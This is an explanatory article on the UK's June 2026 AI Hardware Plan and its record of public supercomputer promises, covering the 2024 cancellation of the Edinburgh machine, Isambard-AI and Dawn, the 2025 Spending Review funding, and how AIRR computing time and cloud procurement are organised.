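# How Britain's June 2026 AI Hardware Plan fits its record of public compute promises

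## Public computing power and how a spending promise becomes a machine

The UK AI Hardware Plan is a British government policy for the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 8 June 2026, during London Tech Week, an annual industry gathering. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists over £1.1 billion of public and private investment, and the largest item by far is a £750 million supercomputer for British researchers. Ministers had been promising public supercomputers since 2023, but in August 2024 a new government cancelled one that its predecessor had announced for Edinburgh.

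The plan mostly kept Britain's earlier promise, because the new machine belongs to a programme that ministers had already pledged in 2025 to expand, and the revived project at Edinburgh continues beside it. The plan also changed the promise's purpose by setting aside more than half of the machine's budget for specialised chips of the kind that young British firms hope to sell. It is less certain how firm the promise is, since by early December 2026 the government had announced contracts worth only about a fifth of the £750 million.

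### Why a state buys compute

Compute is the processing power that AI and much of modern science need, and it comes from chips housed in data centres. AI uses it for training and inference. In training, a developer builds a model by running huge quantities of text, images or measurements through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers a little at a time, often for weeks, on thousands of closely linked chips. Inference is the running of the finished model, such as when somebody asks it a question or gives it a scan to read. It continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and can spread over many smaller machines. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government's plan for public and private capacity to 2030, forecast that inference would make up most of the demand.

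Private firms own nearly all of this capacity, and DSIT expected that to continue. The Compute Roadmap put private investment in British AI data centres at £44 billion over the previous twelve months, compared with up to £2 billion of public money spread over the years to 2030.

The first argument for public machines is that the private market serves some researchers badly. A university chemist who wants to train a model of protein shapes has no customers to pay for it, and commercial cloud prices soon use up a research grant. DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) gives "acute under-provision" of specialised public compute as the reason for the government's AI programme. According to the Compute Roadmap, the shortage left existing machines oversubscribed, and some researchers took their work elsewhere or settled for smaller projects. Owning a machine also lets the government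 decide who may use it. DSIT wanted to direct compute to national priorities, protect sensitive data, and guarantee time for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models for dangers.

Some evidence suggests that the spending returns more than it costs. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 for every £1 of public money spent on ARCHER2, the general scientific machine at Edinburgh. For AI compute, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a central estimate of £6 per £1 from another official study. Public bodies commissioned both estimates. Both are averages, so they don't show whether the next £750 million would earn as much, or whether renting the same capacity from a cloud company would have earned more.

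The public machines' share of the country's computing is harder to establish. Salmon reported an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that national programmes meet around 15% of British demand for advanced compute, and just under a third of academic use. Technopolis also put total British demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The 15% can hardly be a share of that total. Isambard-AI, the largest public AI machine, has 5,448 chips of the same generation, and running them all every hour of the year would supply about 48 million chip-hours, less than 0.2% of 33 billion. The 15% more likely describes where survey respondents do their work, and Technopolis warned that users of national facilities were probably over-represented among them. Academics do depend on public compute, but it is tiny relative to the needs of the whole economy.

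The claim of a shortage also needs qualifying, because an official evaluation of the programme's first phase, which Salmon covered too, found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied. It added that demand was already starting to approach the system's limits as the government gave time on the machines to start-ups it backs. The argument for a much bigger machine therefore rests mainly on expected growth. Technopolis forecast 1.1 trillion H100-hours a year by 2031, around thirty times the present figure, and a forecast of that size could be far off.

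### Two programmes, each with a £750 million machine

Britain runs two large public compute programmes, and people often take one for the other.

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small and medium-sized firms and public bodies free use of AI supercomputers. It began in 2023, and its first two machines were Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. In 2025, a small firm developing a product could apply for up to 20,000 chip-hours to use within three months. According to Salmon, 43 universities had run 414 projects on the two machines by the time of the evaluation. The June 2026 plan adds a supercomputer to the AIRR. DSIT calls the new machine heterogeneous, meaning it will combine several kinds of chip.

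The national supercomputer serves science in general. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, hosts the current machine, ARCHER2, and will host its successor, which belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research. The supercomputer's main work is simulation, in which researchers write the equations that govern a physical system and have the machine solve them step by step. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) gives blood flow in the heart, heatwaves, flood defences and volcanic eruptions as examples. The division of labour is not strict, because DSIT specified chips for the successor that can handle AI as well as simulation, but the budgets and owners are separate.

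| | New AIRR machine | Next national supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | AI, especially inference | Simulation and general science |
| Price | £750 million | Up to £750 million |
| Public body in charge | DSIT, when the plan appeared | UKRI |
| Site | Still open in July 2026 | University of Edinburgh |
| Progress | Search for a host began in summer 2026 | Frame of the building complete in September 2026 |

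Some press coverage in June 2026 confused the two. Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, an article for the trade site RCR Wireless, correctly assigned the new machine to the AIRR but said it would open at the University of Edinburgh by 2030. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (AiF) made the same mistake on the day of the announcement, in *Великобритания создаст национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ за 750 млн фунтов* (2026). DSIT had not yet chosen a site. Seven weeks later, its *Expression of Interest* (2026) still invited organisations to put themselves forward, and it described UKRI's national service as a separate investment that the AIRR complements.

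The two sums are easy to confuse because both are £750 million and because ministers had announced money for both programmes within days of each other in June 2025, also around London Tech Week. UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* distinguished the programmes at the time, describing the Edinburgh money as "a further" sum on top of £1 billion for AI compute. Construction began in Edinburgh on 25 June 2026, barely two weeks after the plan came out, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). That month, University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* correctly called the Edinburgh money "a second, separate £750m". Anyone who merges the two sums will conclude either that the government announced the Edinburgh machine twice or that it is spending half the actual amount.

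### AI exaflops and exascale

The two programmes also measure their machines in units that sound alike. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The AIRR's target is in AI exaflops, of which DSIT counted 21 in 2025 and promised 420 by 2030. The usual landmark for scientific machines is exascale, which means one exaflop at high precision.

Precision here means the number of digits the computer keeps. Scientific simulation normally uses 64 bits for each number, which gives about sixteen significant digits. A weather model needs them because each step starts from the result of the last, and small rounding errors can grow over many steps. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, needs less precision. Its output depends on many numbers at once, and engineers have found that it works well with 16 bits, or even with 8, which give only one or two digits. Calculations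 on shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory, so a chip can do many more of them in a second.

The gap is large enough to change what a headline figure means. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map of British facilities, uses Nvidia's rating for the H100 of 3,958 trillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision. Multiplying that by the 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI gives 21.6 billion billion, or 21.6 exaflops, almost exactly the 21 AI exaflops that DSIT claimed. At 64 bits, the scientific measure, Nvidia rates the same chip at no more than about 67 trillion, roughly a sixtieth as many. That puts Isambard-AI below 0.4 of an exaflop, well short of exascale.

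AI exaflops cannot be converted at a fixed rate into the 64-bit exaflops that define exascale, because the ratio differs from chip to chip and some chips designed for inference cannot do 64-bit arithmetic at all. AI exaflops are also usually the manufacturer's theoretical peak, while engineers normally establish exascale by running a standard test on the finished machine. The 420 AI exaflops promised for 2030 are therefore not equivalent to 420 exascale computers, and the AIRR and the Edinburgh machine cannot be ranked by comparing their exaflop figures. For this reason, the map's running total excludes machines built mainly around general-purpose processors.

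### Five stages of a promise

A public supercomputer project passes through five stages: announcement, Spending Review allocation, business case, contract and operation. Ministers tend to describe all five as "investing £750 million", although the risk of cancellation differs greatly between them.

An announcement is a minister's public statement of a sum and an aim, and it isn't binding. A successor can drop it, and the money may never have been budgeted. Politicians still disagree about whether money was set aside for the Edinburgh machine cancelled in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025) reports DSIT's explanation that the previous government had promised the money but never formally allocated it, which Conservatives have repeatedly disputed. The government has changed again since the June 2026 plan. The web page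 for DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* is now labelled as published under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", and by November a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was publishing the studies of the AIRR.

The next step is the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. An allocation makes a project much safer because the department can plan to spend the money, but the project is still only partly protected. Many allocations are ceilings, such as the "up to £750 million" for Edinburgh. A department that runs short can also move money between projects, and spending planned for the last years of the period is the easiest to postpone. Much of the AIRR money comes late in the period. DSIT expected annual investment to rise gradually and pass £300 million only in 2029.

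Once a project has a budget, officials still have to write a business case that explains why the country needs the machine, compares it with the alternatives, estimates its lifetime cost and sets out who will build and run it. The Treasury has to approve the largest projects, usually more than once as the details are settled. A project can fail at this stage because it looks like poor value or because no site has enough electricity. Much is still undecided at this point. In its notice to possible hosts, DSIT asked for evidence on power, cooling, building costs and energy prices, warned that any award would be "subject to DSIT’s governance, approvals, budget availability and policy priorities", and kept the right to stop the process altogether.

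A contract makes a spending promise harder to abandon, because the government usually has to pay if it withdraws. Before a contract is signed, a procurement can fail for lack of good bids, or a losing bidder can challenge it in court. After signing, the main risk is that the supplier delivers late or not at all. That risk is higher when the chips are new, as they are under the Advance Market Commitment (AMC), a government promise to buy novel inference chips before they are proven in the market. A single machine can also need several contracts. DSIT divided the £750 million into £150 million for the AMC, £250 million for other specialised hardware, and £350 million for established suppliers' equipment, the data centre and related infrastructure.

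The first of these contracts arrived late, as DSIT had meant to award the AMC in the summer of 2026. Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), a press release of 8 December, dates the announcement of contracts for three British chip firms, OLIX, Fractile and Lumai, to the previous Sunday. The contracts total more than £140 million, close to the size of the AMC, and fit its purpose. The same release describes the supercomputer as a whole only as a commitment that the government is "advancing", so some of the chips have reached the fourth stage before the building meant to house them.

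Operation begins when researchers can use the machine. A signed contract does not fix that date, because buildings and grid connections run late. In July 2025 DSIT expected the new Edinburgh computer to come online in early 2027; by June 2026 EPCC was expecting the site to be finished in the autumn of that year. A finished machine also needs electricity and staff for as long as it runs, and DSIT said only that it "may" add money for running costs to the £750 million. Other countries also keep building supercomputers. Salmon noted that in the twelve months to November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

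## The promises of 2023 and the cancellation of August 2024

Conservative ministers promised about £1.6 billion for public compute between March and November 2023. In August 2024 their Labour successors withdrew £1.3 billion of it. The remaining £300 million paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn. The 2023 documents help establish whether the £1.3 billion was ever funded.

### The Future of Compute Review

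The promises began with an independent panel that assessed what computing power the country would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, led the panel's four other members. Their report, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), came out on 6 March 2023. Ghahramani addressed it to Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, and Michelle Donelan, who ran the newly created DSIT. The panel found that Britain had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and that its fastest machine ranked 28th. Existing facilities served AI researchers especially poorly.

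Most of the panel's ten recommendations concerned planning, skills, security and international cooperation. Two of them called for large machines.

One was an exascale supercomputer, which the panel wanted the government to build in two steps. The first would provide at least 250 petaflops straight away, which is a quarter of an exaflop and roughly ten times the power of ARCHER2. The second would bring the machine to a full exaflop by 2026, and no more than two years after the first step, so that the old and new parts would still work together. The panel recommended stages because many British scientific programs needed rewriting before they could use such a machine, and a government that bought it all at once would pay for capacity that its researchers were not ready to use.

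The other was the AI Research Resource. The panel asked for at least 3,000 top-specification AI chips by the summer of 2023, which gave ministers only a few months. It wanted enough capacity for every AI researcher in the country to try out ideas and for some large training runs.

Two of the panel's smaller suggestions look more interesting now than they probably did then. The panel thought mid-sized public machines should try out a wider range of AI chips than the exascale computer would use. It also proposed that the government act as "buyer of first resort" for new technology to make computing greener, which is close to the reasoning behind the 2026 commitment to buy novel inference chips. The panel ended by warning against piecemeal action, and its first example was "a vision without funding".

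### The March 2023 Budget

Nine days later, in the UK government's *Spring Budget 2023 speech* (2023) on 15 March, Chancellor Hunt committed "around £900m" to carrying out the review's recommendations for an exascale supercomputer. He attached no conditions and did not mention the AI Research Resource.

The Budget document published with the speech promised less for each project than the speech implied, and made the funding conditional. Silicon UK's *Budget 2023* (2023) quotes the passage, in which the Treasury said it would invest a combined sum in the region of £900 million in the exascale machine and the AI resource, "subject to the usual business case processes". Each project had completed the first of its five stages, and the Treasury had said in print that another still lay ahead.

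On the same day, someone in Parliament asked DSIT which department's budget the £900 million would come from and when the government would spend it. George Freeman, the science minister, replied a week later. In *ICT* (Freeman, 2023), he repeated the sum, added that it was "subject to business case approval", and said that the first investments would start that year. He did not name a department or give a timetable, but promised further information once officials had finished the business case.

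### Edinburgh, Bletchley Park and the Autumn Statement

In October 2023 DSIT, still under Donelan, chose the University of Edinburgh for the exascale machine. According to Data Center Dynamics (2024), the computer was due to start operating in 2025 at the university's Advanced Computing Facility. The university had spent £31 million on a new wing to house it, about 4% of the computer's planned £800 million cost, before the government had secured the rest of the money.

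The announcements made the machine sound more settled than it was. The university said it would be 50 times faster than any computer then in the country, a figure that the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* repeats. This must refer to the finished system, since ARCHER2 has an estimated peak of 28 petaflops and 50 times that is 1.4 exaflops. The government had chosen only what UKRI, the following month, called a "preferred location" for the much smaller first phase.

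On 1 November 2023, the first day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Donelan raised the AIRR's budget to £300 million. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023) explains that this tripled the £100 million set out in the March Budget. The money would pay for Dawn at Cambridge as well as Isambard-AI, which the government had already announced for Bristol. Together, the two machines would increase Britain's public AI computing capacity at least thirtyfold. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the dangers of advanced models and later became the AI Security Institute, would have priority on both.

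Three weeks later, on 22 November, Hunt added £500 million. The UK government's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023) spread this over "the next two financial years" (April 2024 to March 2026) and put total planned investment in compute at more than £1.5 billion.

Ministers were vague about what the £500 million would buy. BBC's *£500m for AI 'innovation centres' announced by chancellor* reported that Hunt wanted more "innovation centres" after the success of the supercomputing centres in Edinburgh and Bristol. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023), a press release published the next day, described the same money as an expansion of the AIRR, but named no site, machine or opening date for this second phase. The Edinburgh project, by contrast, had a host and a building.

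### What Labour dropped and what it kept

Labour won the general election in July 2024. At the end of that month the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told MPs that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion gap in the public finances, and asked departments to find £3.1 billion in savings. A few days later the BBC reported that DSIT had shelved £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for the AIRR. Peter Kyle, the department's new Labour head, had already told the organisations affected. Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* (2024) put the decision alongside Reeves's other early savings, including pausing road and rail projects and ending universal winter fuel payments for pensioners.

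DSIT did not cut the AIRR's first £300 million. Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives* (2024) reported that the programme had already received that money.

These announcements promised a total of £1.6 billion. Hunt's £900 million, Donelan's £300 million and Hunt's later £500 million add up to £1.7 billion, but the first two figures both include the same £100 million for the AIRR. The table shows how much money remained promised after each decision.

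| Date | Minister | Decision | Edinburgh | AIRR | Total promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023 | Jeremy Hunt | About £900m in the Budget | £800m | £100m | £900m |
| 1 November 2023 | Michelle Donelan | £200m more for the AIRR | £800m | £300m | £1.1bn |
| 22 November 2023 | Jeremy Hunt | £500m more for the AIRR | £800m | £800m | £1.6bn |
| August 2024 | Peter Kyle | Withdrawal of £1.3bn | None | £300m | £300m |

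The Budget passage quoted above does not give a separate figure for Edinburgh. The £800 million is what remains of the £900 million after the AIRR's £100 million, and it matches the sum that DSIT withdrew. Donelan's extra £200 million was most likely additional money rather than a transfer from the exascale budget. A transfer would have left the total after November at only £1.4 billion, but the Treasury put it at more than £1.5 billion in the Autumn Statement.

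Some reports of the cancellation overstated the Conservative promises. Computer Weekly and Public Finance both reported £800 million for the supercomputer from the 2023 Budget and about £900 million separately for the AIRR. Together, these sums would mean that Hunt promised £1.7 billion in March 2023, nearly double the real figure.

The decision surprised people who had known the project was at risk. In Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024), John Womersley, an adviser at the university and a former head of the public body that runs Britain's large scientific facilities, said colleagues at Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down but believed it would likely go ahead". He compared the cancellation with the previous government's decision to abandon the Birmingham to Manchester section of the HS2 railway, and concluded that the Treasury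 was in charge. The university hoped for an urgent meeting with Kyle.

However, Womersley thought a country should not put too much of its budget into the most powerful machines. He reckoned that for every problem that needed a full exascale computer, ten needed a tenth of its power and a hundred needed a hundredth. Britain also could not easily switch to the European Union's exascale project. It had stayed out for years, reasoning that a computer of its own would be slightly less advanced but entirely at its disposal.

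The technology industry mostly wanted to know what would replace the lost money. Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, who had sat on Ghahramani's panel, told the BBC that the government had to make new proposals quickly or fall behind other countries. DSIT's answer was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford only a week before the cancellation became public. The department therefore withdrew the old promises before it had decided what it needed. Ministers brought back the Edinburgh machine in June 2025, ten months after the cancellation.

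### Did the money exist?

Labour's fullest account is in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), the transcript of a hearing on 5 November 2024. Lord Wei asked Kyle what would replace the £1.3 billion and offered to leave aside the politics of whether it had been funded. Kyle addressed the funding anyway. He told the peers that all of the money was "unfunded, uncosted" and had no Treasury allocation, and that nobody had managed to produce "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" that confirmed it. He concluded that there had been no programme for him to cut.

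Kyle said he had three choices. DSIT could take the money, including £800 million for one project, from other parts of its budget. It could keep talking about the supercomputer as if it were funded, which Kyle called "smoke and mirrors". Or it could look for new money, but the Treasury had none to give.

The Conservatives replied with two different arguments. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, told the BBC in August 2024 that when the election was called, officials had been expecting DSIT to underspend that year's budget. According to The Stack, his colleague Alan Mak went further in May 2025, telling the House of Commons that the Edinburgh project "was fully funded by the Conservatives", and Kyle replied that the "money never existed".

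Taken literally, Kyle's remark about the missing piece of paper is too strong. DSIT announced the £500 million in its own press release in November 2023, and the day after the March Budget the UK government issued a release presenting the Chancellor's science pledges, worth almost £3.5 billion, as support for the department. Freeman's written answer was also a DSIT document. Hunt's pledges were in the Treasury's printed documents too, although Kyle had complained earlier in the hearing of programmes that prime ministers and chancellors had announced "verbally".

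Those papers give totals and, for the £500 million, a period of two years, but none of them allocates a sum to DSIT's budget for a particular year. Freeman's answer is the most informative of them, because he was asked the very question that Labour and the Conservatives later disputed. If DSIT had already received the £900 million, its minister could have said so.

The timing of the payments also weakens the "fully funded" claim. The 2021 Spending Review, the last before the election, set departments' budgets only to March 2025. The Edinburgh computer was due to start that year, and the largest payments for a supercomputer usually fall around delivery, so much of the £800 million would probably have come due after those budgets ended. The second half of the AIRR's £500 million certainly would have. The Treasury can add to a department's budget between reviews, so some money for 2024–25 may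 have been in place, but funding for later years depended on a Spending Review that the Conservatives never held.

Griffith's point about an underspend could be true without answering Kyle, because money left over in one year does not give a department a budget for the next three. A department may even underspend because a large project is running late. In the statement the BBC printed, Griffith did not claim that DSIT had set aside £800 million for Edinburgh.

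The Conservative case is somewhat stronger for the AIRR. In the Autumn Statement the Treasury said that the government "will be investing" the £500 million and named the two years, and that sentence did not make the money conditional on a business case. Labour took office three months into the first of those years. A reader in November 2023 could reasonably have taken this for a firmer commitment than the one to Edinburgh, even though the government had said much less about what it would build.

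Kyle's claim that the programme "did not exist" is harder to defend than his claim about its budget. By August 2024 the exascale project had a site and a new building. In September 2024 UKRI, which answers to DSIT, added a note to its website saying that the project "has been paused, not cancelled". Two months later, Kyle told the Lords that there had been nothing to cancel. On the same web page, UKRI said its large computing projects would go ahead only once funding had been identified, which supports Kyle's claim about the budget.

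Kyle also left a fourth choice off the list he gave the committee. DSIT could have kept the project going at low cost until the next Spending Review and asked for the money then, perhaps starting with the smaller first phase that Ghahramani's panel had recommended. Kyle told the peers that he wanted to plan for the needs of 2024 rather than those of "three years ago", when ministers had made many of the promises, but Hunt had promised the £900 million only twenty months before.

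On the available evidence, Labour was largely right that the Edinburgh money had never reached DSIT's budget, and the Conservatives have not produced a document to support their claim that it was "fully funded". A published budget settlement showing the sum could still overturn that judgement. Withdrawing the promise was still a decision, and Kyle had more room to decide otherwise than the phrase "did not exist" suggests. Hunt also bears some responsibility for the confusion, because he told the House of Commons about a commitment but left the condition to the printed report.

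### Isambard-AI

The AIRR's first phase survived the change of government because it was much further along than the cancelled projects. By the summer of 2024 Dawn was already installed and Isambard-AI was under construction, so cancelling would have saved little and left Isambard-AI unfinished.

In September 2023, the government chose the University of Bristol to host Isambard-AI, named after the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Two months later it put the cost at £225 million, three quarters of the AIRR's £300 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, built Isambard-AI around 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally designed to draw images that is also very good at the arithmetic of neural networks. Because the two share a package, data passes between them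 much faster than it would between separate chips.

UKRI announced in November 2023 that the machine would be operational in the summer of 2024. Bristol and HPE tried to save time by installing it in two parts and by housing it in prefabricated modules at a science park outside the city instead of building a conventional data centre. The first part, with 168 chips, or about 3% of the planned machine, was running in 2024, so some researchers could begin to adapt their programs before the remaining 5,280 chips arrived. It was useful for testing but too small to train a large model in a reasonable time.

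The full system took another year. In June 2025, when the government announced the return of the Edinburgh project, it was still describing the AIRR as "coming into operation soon". Selected researchers used the machine before the official opening. A government press release mentions an early pilot for academics in biosciences, advanced materials and basic AI research. The government expected their training runs to be among the most demanding that academics had ever carried out on British machines. Another group was using a model to search 68 million chemical combinations for reactions that could make industry cleaner.

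Kyle opened Isambard-AI, the main machine of the AIRR's first phase, on 17 July 2025, about a year later than UKRI had promised. He had already withdrawn the second phase.

A year's delay matters with this hardware, which Ghahramani's panel said typically lasts five to seven years. Even so, Bristol went from budget announcement to a working national machine in a little over twenty months, which is quick for a public project of this size. The Edinburgh computer had a half-year head start from Hunt's Budget speech, but it had no contract to protect it when the government changed.

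### Dawn

Dawn is the smaller of the two and came first. The University of Cambridge built it with Intel, which supplied more than a thousand GPUs, and Dell, which supplied the servers. UKRI expected it to be fully operational by the end of 2023 and said it would then be the largest public AI machine in Britain by a wide margin. The AIRR had £75 million left in its budget after Isambard-AI, so the programme could have spent at most that much on Dawn.

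The two computers use chips from rival manufacturers, and a program written for one does not automatically run well on the other. UKRI planned to link them so that researchers could use both at the same time. The link would be Scientific OpenStack, a shared layer of cloud software that Cambridge developed with StackHPC, a small Bristol firm. In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

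Together the two machines have about 6,500 AI chips, more than twice the 3,000 that Ghahramani's panel had asked for, although the panel had wanted them two years earlier. Nearly all the technology came from abroad. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* lists the AIRR's industrial partners as Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel, all American companies. Britain contributed to the chips mainly indirectly, through processor designs from Arm, which has its headquarters in Cambridge. The general-purpose half of each GH200 uses these designs.

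## The new pledges of 2025 and early 2026

Ministers began promising public compute again in January 2025, five months after withdrawing £1.3 billion of earlier commitments. By mid-June 2025 they had pledged more than they had withdrawn, with the backing of a Spending Review. The first new machine, a computer in Cambridge called Zenith, did not officially launch until June 2026, and its early access service began that August.

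### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations that Matt Clifford had been preparing since the previous summer. The first six concerned infrastructure. Clifford recommended that the government produce a long-term plan for the country's AI computing within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment, expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and let "programme directors" steer the AIRR's computing time towards particular missions. According to the law firm Wiggin, he imagined the AIRR growing into "mission-oriented clusters" of compute, data and talent. The other three recommendations covered special zones for private data centres, the security and environmental costs of AI infrastructure, and shared computing with friendly countries.

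The government agreed to all six on the same day, though two of its commitments fell short of what Clifford had asked for. He had asked for a ten-year investment commitment, and DSIT offered a ten-year "roadmap". He had also asked for programme directors, and DSIT promised "mission-focused plans" for allocating compute without mentioning any appointments. DSIT could hardly have promised ten years of money in January, because the Treasury had not yet settled its budget for the next few years.

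The most concrete part of the response was a new supercomputer that would at least double the AIRR's capacity. DSIT said it would start work on the business case immediately and settle the site and suppliers during 2025. DSIT declined to tell the trade site Data Center Dynamics (DCD) what the machine would cost, what hardware it would use or when it would be running. DCD concluded that the project was at a very early stage and called the announcement "something of a u-turn".

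Peter Kyle announced this supercomputer without a price or a business case, two months after he had dismissed talk of an unfunded one as "smoke and mirrors". The comparison is a little unfair to him, because DSIT admitted in the same document that the business case was still to come, and a Spending Review was due within months. But the machine was no further along in January 2025 than the Edinburgh computer had been in March 2023.

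DSIT also extended the life of ARCHER2, the ageing national supercomputer, to November 2026.

### The money of June 2025

The funding followed in two announcements. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced an extra £1 billion at the opening of London Tech Week to expand the country's AI compute twentyfold. Days later, on 11 June, Rachel Reeves confirmed up to £750 million for the national supercomputer at Edinburgh.

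The Edinburgh money was a Spending Review allocation, since Reeves announced it as part of the review. Starmer presented the £1 billion separately, but it most likely came out of the same settlement. Digital Health's *UK's Compute Roadmap will harness AI to develop medical cures* describes it as "set aside in the spending review", the trade body techUK described it the same way, and DSIT planned to spend it over the review period. Both programmes had therefore reached the second of the five stages, which the Conservatives' promises for Edinburgh probably never did.

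Edinburgh got back slightly less than Kyle had withdrawn (up to £750 million instead of £800 million), and the AIRR got about twice as much (£1 billion instead of £500 million). The UK government said DSIT and UKRI would still check that the Edinburgh machine's size was good value for money. DSIT later rounded the whole package to "up to £2 billion". The two programmes account for about £1.75 billion of that, and the rest was presumably for software, skills and smaller systems.

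### The Compute Roadmap

DSIT had promised its compute strategy for spring 2025 and published it on 17 July as the Compute Roadmap. The department warned of a "cliff-edge" because most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It also considered the system fragmented. A map in the roadmap shows public computers in eleven places, many of them built for one branch of science. The DiRAC machines for theoretical physicists, for example, are spread over four cities. Researchers whose work crossed two fields could struggle to find out which machine to apply for, and companies often could not get access at all.

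To prevent another cliff-edge, DSIT promised a "multi-year funding model" with regular replacement of machines and enough notice to plan for it. This addressed the main lesson of 2023 and 2024, and the Spending Review provided some funding, but only until about 2030. Under the roadmap's timetable, the government would renew its commitments in the next Spending Review. Clifford's ten-year investment commitment had become a ten-year roadmap in January and, by July, a plan with about five years of funding. No minister can bind a future Treasury, so this may have been as much as DSIT could offer, but the AIRR's users would face the same uncertainty again at the end of the decade.

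Edinburgh would also have a gap of a few months between supercomputers unless DSIT extended ARCHER2 again. ARCHER2's existing extension ran out in November 2026, and the new machine was due in early 2027.

DSIT chose a mix of publicly owned supercomputers and rented cloud capacity for the AIRR, partly for technical reasons. Training needs the fast internal network of a purpose-built supercomputer, because a slow connection leaves expensive chips waiting for one another's results. DSIT expected the cloud to suit sudden peaks in demand and inference, which is easier to spread out. Renting is also quicker than building, but it leaves the government with no machine when the contract ends.

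DSIT was interested in private partners for the owned machines too. Companies might design, build and possibly operate new supercomputers, while the government kept control over security and access. In the roadmap, DSIT only launched a programme to look for such partnerships. A year later, when it invited organisations to host its next large machine, it required a research organisation to lead any bid, so companies could take part only as junior partners.

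In January DSIT had promised to choose a site and suppliers that year for a supercomputer that would double the AIRR, but the list of next steps in July did not include this. The immediate steps were the search for private partners, the purchase of cloud capacity, and AIRRPORT, a single website through which researchers would use all the AIRR's machines.

### Who gets the computing time

DSIT thought the old rules were wrong to reward operators for keeping their machines full, which favoured many modest projects. Under the roadmap, the AIRR would make "big bets" on ambitious research. It would be open to everyone, but users would not get equal time.

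The roadmap divides the computing time into three tracks. The first is for general use and offers short projects with a fairly simple application. The second is for science that serves national missions, such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medical research, and DSIT allocates it through themed competitions. The third is reserved for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. Each body decides how to use its share, but DSIT did not say in the roadmap how large either share would be. The Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million of its own, backs British AI companies and can give them computing time as well as money.

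These rules lead to very unequal allocations. In June 2026, DSIT was offering newcomers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months through a route called Gateway, equivalent to about five chips running continuously. A larger route, Innovator, had offered between 50,000 and 150,000 hours over six months, equivalent to at most 34 chips. For companies that the Sovereign AI Unit supports, the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* puts the limit at a million hours, a hundred times the Gateway maximum and about 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

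The reserved track soon attracted more demand than it could meet. In June 2026 Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million chip-hours, well above the roughly 48 million that Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The 67 million overstates what applicants needed, because they had good reason to request a lot of free computing time, but Sovereign AI did double the time available to its start-ups. Until new machines arrived, that time had to come from capacity that academics and other small firms also used.

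The roadmap adopted Clifford's missions but not his proposal for programme directors. The Sovereign AI Unit has much of the independence he wanted for the directors, but its purpose is to build up companies, whereas the directors would have led research programmes.

### Renting from the cloud

The cloud purchase was supposed to be the quick part of the expansion. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a September notice to suppliers, set out a £250 million contract, including about £36 million of value-added tax. One cloud provider would supply a guaranteed base supply of AI chips, and the department could pay for more when it needed them. DSIT expected to invite bids in early November and award the contract on 16 March 2026.

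It did not keep to those dates. A December notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, gave 18 May as the likely start, and by February the date had moved to 23 June, a slip of more than three months in total in less than five months.

DSIT had also changed what it wanted to buy. In its February notice, *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), it sought a single broker to hire capacity from several cloud providers, connect it to the AIRR's website, and handle forecasting, security and support. This should give researchers a wider choice of chips and make the AIRR less dependent on one provider, though it would add an intermediary's fee. The total stayed at £250 million, but the contract would now end in March 2029 instead of March 2030, with an option to extend it by a year. DSIT was still asking suppliers whether the idea was feasible and the timetable realistic.

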